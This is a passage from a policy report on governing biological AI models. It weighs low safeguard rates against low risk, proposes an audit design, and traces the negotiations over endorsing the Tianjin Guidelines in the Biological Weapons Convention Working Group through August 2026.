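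Funders and journals probably explain little of what happened in 2024, because most of their efforts came later. Tessa and Anemone (2025) report in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* that CEPI began a partnership with Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, in September 2025 to build biosecurity into its AI work on vaccines. They also report the first formal endorsement by a leading journal of tiered access to hazardous data, under which readers need approval to see sensitive details. The data came from a study of DNA screening, not from a model release. These measures could well affect models now in development, so anyone who credits the commitments with an improvement in 2026 or 2027 will have to account for them.

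Other scientists have sometimes pressed developers to restrict their models less, as they did with AlphaFold 3. Researchers rarely complain as loudly that a model is too open, so a developer concerned about its reputation may find it safer to publish everything.

### Two readings of the low numbers

Critics of voluntary codes can read the 1.4 per cent as a failure. When the period Epoch AI covered began, the commitments had been public for six months and the Tianjin Guidelines for three years. Almost no specialised developer has a documented safeguard, and the Index found no sign that developers make the more worrying tools harder to get. If codes had changed practice, one would expect at least the riskiest models to be more tightly controlled than the rest.

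But a low count would also be the right result if most models were harmless. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up almost half of Epoch AI's database, and much of that work is about medicines and enzymes. A team predicting how well an enzyme survives in washing powder, for example, has nothing dangerous to filter out. The Index rated 29 of the 57 tools it scored as needing no immediate action. Those 57 were among the most advanced, so the share needing action is presumably lower among ordinary tools.

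The pattern of safeguards gives this second reading some further support. If Epoch AI counted every frontier language model as notable, then about 4 of its roughly 50 notable specialised models (8 per cent) have a safeguard, compared with little more than 1 per cent of the others. Villalobos and Atanasov saw the same tendency in the earlier data. Developers of prominent models seem to take more care, but this may not be a response to risk, because they also have more money and face more scrutiny.

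The available figures don't show whether the developers of the Index's 13 red tools are among those with safeguards on the about 17 specialised models identified by Epoch AI. The two counts come from different lists and partly different years, and Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which tools its analysts scored. There is good reason to withhold the names, since they would help anyone looking for a dangerous tool, but without them outsiders can't match red tools to safeguards or to signatories.

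Neither reading accounts well for models that build on other models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are adaptations of an existing one, and 58 of them start from ESM-2, a protein model whose weights Meta published in 2022. The developer of a small adaptation may reasonably think it adds little to what anyone could already do, but further training can also give a harmless model a worrying ability. A code written in 2024 could not have affected the release of ESM-2, so some of what critics count against the codes is something the codes could not have prevented.

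On present evidence, low risk probably explains why most of these models have no safeguards, since so many of them do ordinary work. It doesn't explain why some red tools are fully open. A few of those would matter more than a thousand harmless enzyme models, and the overall percentage gives almost no information about them. The underlying problem, as *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* makes clear, is that researchers still lack basic measurements of what these models can do.

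### An audit that could decide between them

An audit would have to measure each model's danger and precautions separately. The auditors would start with Epoch AI's full records on safeguards and with the red and amber tools, whose names the Index's analysts could share in confidence. They would add a random sample of ordinary models, because experts who choose which models to examine may overlook a dangerous one in an obscure paper.

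One team would then test each model on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, without knowing which developers had signed anything or added safeguards. It would test open models again after a fixed amount of further training and compare all the results with those of older public tools. A model would count as dangerous only if it clearly outperformed the older tools on a task that matters for causing large-scale harm. The auditors would need to set that threshold before seeing any results.

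A second team would record what the developers had done. It would read licences, websites and documentation as well as papers, and ask developers for private test reports and meeting minutes dated before the release. It would also ask developers why they had restricted access, and look for documents that support their answers. This would find precautions that Epoch AI's method misses, and distinguish developers who assessed a model and found no risk from those who never considered the risk.

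If the low-risk reading is right, most of the dangerous models should have safeguards, and most of the models without them should be harmless. If the codes failed, the auditors should find a substantial number of dangerous models whose developers took no precautions, including some by signatories. They could also find that developers took precautions that didn't work, which would mean that developers followed the code but it recommended the wrong thing.

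The random sample would have to be fairly large. If the auditors tested 100 ordinary models without safeguards and found none dangerous, the true share could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That would be about 35 models in a field as large as the one Epoch AI surveyed. If they tested 300 and found none dangerous, the upper limit would fall to about 1 per cent, or 12 models. Even then, the sample would probably include too few dangerous models for a precise estimate about signatories, so the audit could judge the state of the field with more confidence than the effect of a particular code.

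RAND's planned observatory could take on part of this work. RAND intends to track new tools, publish summaries and give trusted governments more detailed assessments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own models and find suitable voluntary safeguards. The calculator would help a team that doesn't know where to begin, but it could not replace the tests because its ratings would depend on what developers enter. The auditors would have to be as discreet as the Index's analysts and publish totals without naming the models. They could privately warn the developer of a dangerous model, and a developer who controls access could respond the same day. If the weights were already public, it might be most useful to warn the companies that screen DNA orders.

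## Whether governments can agree on one code

Scientists can write a better code, and funders can audit models, without government approval. Supporters of the Tianjin Guidelines still want the States Parties to approve them, because a text that every government backs might have influence in countries where no academy or funder promotes it. China and Pakistan have sought that approval since 2016 but had not obtained it by early October 2026. By then, the sentence under negotiation had become much weaker than their original request.

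### From "approve" to no mention

In 2016 China and Pakistan asked states to approve their model code. The Eighth Review Conference that year could not agree on a programme of work and left that task to a later meeting, according to *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a report by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie. China and Pakistan raised the idea again in a 2018 paper for the Convention's meetings of experts.

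After the academies endorsed the rewritten text in July 2021, states were instead asked to endorse something that scientists had written. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, introduced the Guidelines at a meeting of experts on 2 September, and Bugos reports that China and Pakistan wanted "all stakeholders" to endorse them at the Ninth Review Conference. Many states supported this at the meeting, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In the press, Amber Wang described the launch as part of China's attempt to play a bigger role in biosecurity, amid tension with the United States over the origins of Covid-19.

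In April 2022 China and Pakistan proposed that the Review Conference "endorse" the Guidelines and encourage everyone concerned to use parts of them in their own practices and regulations. They also proposed that states exchange experience of spreading the Guidelines and report the results to the Tenth Review Conference. The reporting might have mattered more than the endorsement, since it would have produced some of the missing evidence about who uses the text. China and Pakistan invited all States Parties to co-sponsor the proposal, but only Brazil had done so at that point. Governments can support a proposal without co-sponsoring it, and the United States also advocated endorsement that year.

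The Ninth Review Conference ended in December 2022 without taking either decision. Delegations could not agree on the usual article-by-article review of the treaty, where earlier conferences had placed their remarks on codes. The shorter final document does not mention the Guidelines, but it leaves out so much else that the omission is weak evidence of opposition to them. The conference did create the Working Group, which gave supporters of the Guidelines another chance.

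### The sentence in the Working Group's draft

The next wording came from the BWC Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer. His *Draft final report of the Working Group* (1 October 2025) would have states "welcome" the Guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". A separate paragraph would have them promote responsibility among "relevant national professionals" through voluntary codes. That phrase could include AI engineers, although neither paragraph mentions AI.

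CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the United States said it could not accept a paragraph endorsing the Tianjin Guidelines without mentioning any others. A new American administration had taken office that January, and Guthrie gave the objection as an example of how political change at home affects what countries say in Geneva.

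By August 2026 Meyer's paragraph had two sentences. In the first, he encouraged states and others to voluntarily use guidelines and existing national or international codes for scientists. In the second, states would "acknowledge the development of" the Tianjin Guidelines, which biology practitioners from States Parties in all regions had drafted.

| Date | Source of the wording | What states would do | Response |
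|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | China and Pakistan | Approve a model code | No approval |
| April 2022 | China, Pakistan and Brazil | Endorse the Guidelines | No mention in the final document |
| October 2025 | Working Group chair | Welcome them as one useful model | American objection in December |
| August 2026 | Working Group chair | Acknowledge their development | American request to delete the sentence |
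| August 2026 | Iran | Take note of them | No agreement |

A government that endorses a text supports its contents. Welcoming a text is favourable but vaguer, and acknowledging its development does little more than recognise that it was written. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The choice between China's verb and Iran's in August 2026 therefore mattered for prestige, but neither verb would have committed a government to the ten principles.

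### The reasons governments gave

Delegations discussed the paragraph on 17 August. The United Nations has published a transcript made by speech recognition, which is not an official record and contains obvious errors. It matches Guthrie's account in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) on the main positions.

The United States accepted the first sentence and asked Meyer to delete the second. The first sentence already partly addressed the American complaint of the previous December, because it encouraged people to use other codes as well. The United States may have wanted those codes listed by name, but it gave no reason in this exchange. China said that only one country had concerns about the reference to the Guidelines and that it would like to know why. It had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and would make no further concessions.

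Russia took the opposite position to the United States. It wanted to remove the general sentence, keep the reference to the Tianjin Guidelines and describe them as a model for voluntary use. Cuba tried to combine the two sentences by encouraging the use of guidelines, "including" the Tianjin Guidelines. Iran could support either version but preferred the wording "take note", while Pakistan wanted to keep "acknowledge". Canada was content with Meyer's paragraph, and Peru suggested calling the Guidelines a useful reference.

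India and the United Arab Emirates gave fuller explanations. India pointed out that three non-governmental institutions had produced the Guidelines outside the Convention, with about 20 participants, and that many countries had taken no part. It did not oppose a reference to the Guidelines, but it wanted to delete "from States Parties" so that nobody would mistake the Guidelines for the Convention's own work. The Emirates did not want to give the Guidelines special status or limit a country's right to use its own regulations. Small changes to the wording could probably satisfy both countries.

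Of the ten delegations that had spoken, only the United States had refused any mention of the Guidelines. Meyer said he would meet some of the delegations to look for other wording. Guthrie's reports on the rest of the week describe progress on several disputes but no agreement on this one.

The United States' request to delete the Tianjin sentence may reflect hostility to a Chinese project, but it may also partly reflect a general preference for leaving things out of the text. That week the United States also resisted wording that had nothing to do with China. It opposed letting donors other than States Parties, such as the European Union, pay into a proposed fund, and did not make its concerns clear. It was also the only delegation not to join an emerging agreement on how to describe geographical and gender balance in a scientific advisory body.

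### How consensus affects the sentence

The Working Group adopts its report by consensus, so a single government can keep the Guidelines out of it. Nine of the ten delegations that spoke supported the Guidelines, but the report cannot include them unless the tenth drops its objection.

The secretariat highlights text in green once delegations have agreed on it in a formal meeting, and in yellow if they have agreed only in informal talks. By the end of the August session, 93.5 per cent of the draft was green or yellow. The report is further from completion than this figure suggests, because agreement on each passage is provisional and no state has to keep to what it accepted if the whole report fails. The remaining disputes include trade restrictions, legally binding verification, the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties and the role of consensus itself.

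Delegations also use one passage as leverage over another. On 18 August, according to another United Nations transcript, Russia would not confirm a sentence about replacement experts until other delegations confirmed wording on verification that the United States was holding back. Russia raised no objection to the list of experts. Any delegation could treat the Tianjin sentence the same way, so whether it appears in the report could depend on a bargain about something else.

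The Working Group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December. As of 7 October, the result was still open. Even if the Working Group adopts a report that includes the sentence, it will only be a recommendation to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which also decides by consensus.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates on 21 August that he was hopeful but that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement, according to the United Nations transcript. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. If governments don't adopt the report, they won't adopt its sentence on the Guidelines either, even if the United States has stopped objecting to it by then.

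### What endorsement would change for a developer

Even if the Review Conference endorsed the Guidelines in 2027, using the strong verb from 2022, the five researchers with the genome model could still publish its weights, because endorsement would not amend the Convention or create a duty for individuals. It would also leave the team's practical questions about data, tests and vetoes unanswered.

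Any effect of endorsement on the team would be indirect. A health ministry could cite an endorsed text when it wrote rules or paid for training. An administrator at one of the universities might find it easier to argue for a biosecurity review, especially in a country where people would distrust a document from China or the United States alone. These effects are plausible but unmeasured. If states only acknowledged that the Guidelines exist, the administrator's argument would be weaker, because the university's lawyers could reply that governments had been careful not to approve them.

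Some other parts of the Working Group's draft, such as staff to promote a code, could matter more to developers than its choice of verb. The Hague guidelines for chemists had such staff. In February 2026, delegations provisionally agreed to expand the role of the Convention's support unit, but they left the number of new staff blank until they know what the rest of the report requires. A few more staff could contact computer science departments and AI conferences if states gave them that job.

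The draft would also create a permanent system of scientific advice. A Review Group open to all states would work with a smaller committee of up to 25 experts, who would serve as individuals and not represent their governments. Temporary groups could study particular subjects, such as which tests reveal whether an open genome model is dangerous after further training, and a voluntary code could then refer to their findings. Delegations have not decided to study those tests, but Meyer opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature.

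Britain objected in August that an advisory body would undermine its own purpose if it held five annual reports until a Review Conference. Delegations then agreed that the Review Group should report to states every year and give the Review Conference a compilation. Annual reporting suits AI better than a five-year cycle, but the advisory system depends on the same consensus as the rest of the draft. Meyer also warned that, without interim arrangements, bodies approved in 2027 might not start work until after the following Review Conference, which Guthrie expects in 2032.

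### Routes that need no consensus

The academies could adapt the Guidelines for model developers and publish them without asking any government. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the existing text that way in 2021, but it has no authority over researchers and only weak connections with computer scientists.

National governments can go further, as China has. Its trial measures for the ethical review of science and technology, which ten government bodies issued jointly, took effect on 1 December 2023. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up an ethics committee if their work in the life sciences, medicine or AI involves sensitive ethical questions. Scientists need the committee's approval before they begin that work. For a short list of riskier activities, outside experts must then review the committee's decision.

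These rules have legal force, although they are called trial measures. Under the 2021 revision of China's law on scientific and technological progress, authorities can stop a project that violates research ethics and recover public money. In serious cases, they can temporarily bar the people responsible from state-funded research.

If one of the five researchers' universities were Chinese, its ethics committee would probably have to review the genome model, because the project combines the life sciences with AI. The list of activities that need outside review covers creating new species that could greatly affect human life or the environment, and algorithms able to influence public opinion, but training a model on genomes is neither. The university would probably judge its own researchers' project, so the problem of self-assessment would remain. In August 2025 China's industry ministry published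 draft ethics measures specifically for AI.

China could write the ten principles, or a stricter version for model developers, into these rules without needing agreement in Geneva. Other governments could do the same in their own systems, but each country's rules would apply only within its borders, as with Danish licensing.

Funders can apply the same rules in different countries through joint projects. A Chinese and a European funder, for instance, could require the same assessment form from both halves of a team and hold back money from both if either published early. This would work less well between China and the United States, because the American funding restrictions of July 2026 may leave few joint projects.

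Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts have continued despite these restrictions. The Tianjin Guidelines came out of one, as did the joint statement on biosecurity by a Chinese arms control association and NTI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing agreed on several limits for AI, including that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological weapons treaty. The participants could not bind a laboratory or a government, but they showed that the two scientific communities can agree on a limit for AI as well as on general principles for biology.

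At the August 2026 session, the directors of the two centres that had drafted the Guidelines were due to sit on the same panel on 18 August, the day after the United States asked to delete the Tianjin sentence. UNODA (2026) listed Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University as speakers at the briefing on mirror biology, which Panama and Peru organised with the Johns Hopkins centre. On 20 August, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were due to brief states on the capabilities and limits of current AI relevant to biological risk.

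A briefing like this helps diplomats more than the developers of specialised models. The three laboratories are best known for general-purpose systems, and nobody on the published speaker list represented the small academic teams that build many of the protein and genome models. People from those teams would need to take part in an expert dialogue for it to produce a code that they recognised as their own.

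Experts also have more freedom than diplomats to disagree in writing. UNIDIR (2026) reports that members of existing scientific advisory bodies, speaking at another event that week, said that openly recording dissent is legitimate and often more useful than a unanimous text. A group drafting a code for developers could, for instance, agree that every open model needs testing before release and set out both sides of the argument over leaving virus genomes out of the training data. Diplomats negotiating by consensus would probably drop the disputed point from the text.

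At a related event, speakers presented tools that governments and institutions can use now. The World Health Organization has an online questionnaire with national and institutional versions. Users answer questions about how they manage biological risks, then receive a score and suggested priorities. A university could use it to find out whether anyone is responsible for reviewing computational work, although the questionnaire is too general to assess a particular model.

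Of these routes, national rules have the most force, while dialogues are most likely to produce the same text in rival countries. To combine the two, Chinese and American experts, including model developers, could agree on a supplement and publish it under their own names. A Chinese ministry could then add it to its ethics rules, and an American funder could add it to its grant conditions, without either government having to endorse a document from the other. This process could begin without a decision by all States Parties, although it would be slower and less complete than a single decision by all of them.

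### The link to China

People who doubt that governments can agree on the Guidelines can point to the text's close ties to China. Its title names a Chinese city, a Chinese ambassador presented it to the Convention, and China has proposed it to states at every stage. A government on bad terms with China may refuse even harmless wording because agreement would look like a Chinese diplomatic success. India's concern about who took part in the 2021 workshops would remain even if relations with China improved.

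Supporters reply that the Guidelines were never only Chinese, since Americans helped draft them. More importantly, the United States advocated endorsement in 2022, when the text, title and Chinese sponsorship were the same as they are now. A link to China therefore can't be enough on its own to prevent American agreement. American policy has changed since then.

This is a strong reply, but it also exposes a weakness in the supporters' case. Joint drafting did not protect the Guidelines when the American government changed its mind. It showed only that specialists from the two countries could agree on principles and that their governments would support the work for a time. On the evidence so far, a link to one country makes a text easier to oppose when politics change, but does not rule out agreement.

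The December session could provide a better test. Meyer could name other documents alongside the Tianjin Guidelines, such as the World Health Organization's 2022 framework for responsible life science research. If the United States then accepted the sentence, its complaint about the lack of other names would look sincere, and the doubters would lose their best example. If it accepted the other documents by name but still insisted on removing the Guidelines, the doubters' case would be much stronger. A collapse of the whole report would be weak evidence either way, because a dispute over verification or trade could have caused it.

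Testing the supporters' view will take longer and has to happen outside the Convention. They would be right if universities and funders in both China and the United States adopted the same supplement for model developers and kept using it through the next political dispute. If American institutions accepted the supplement only once "Tianjin" was gone from its title, the doubters would be right that the name was an obstacle but wrong about the content. If the supplement spread only in China and countries close to it, despite having American authors, joint drafting would have made little difference.
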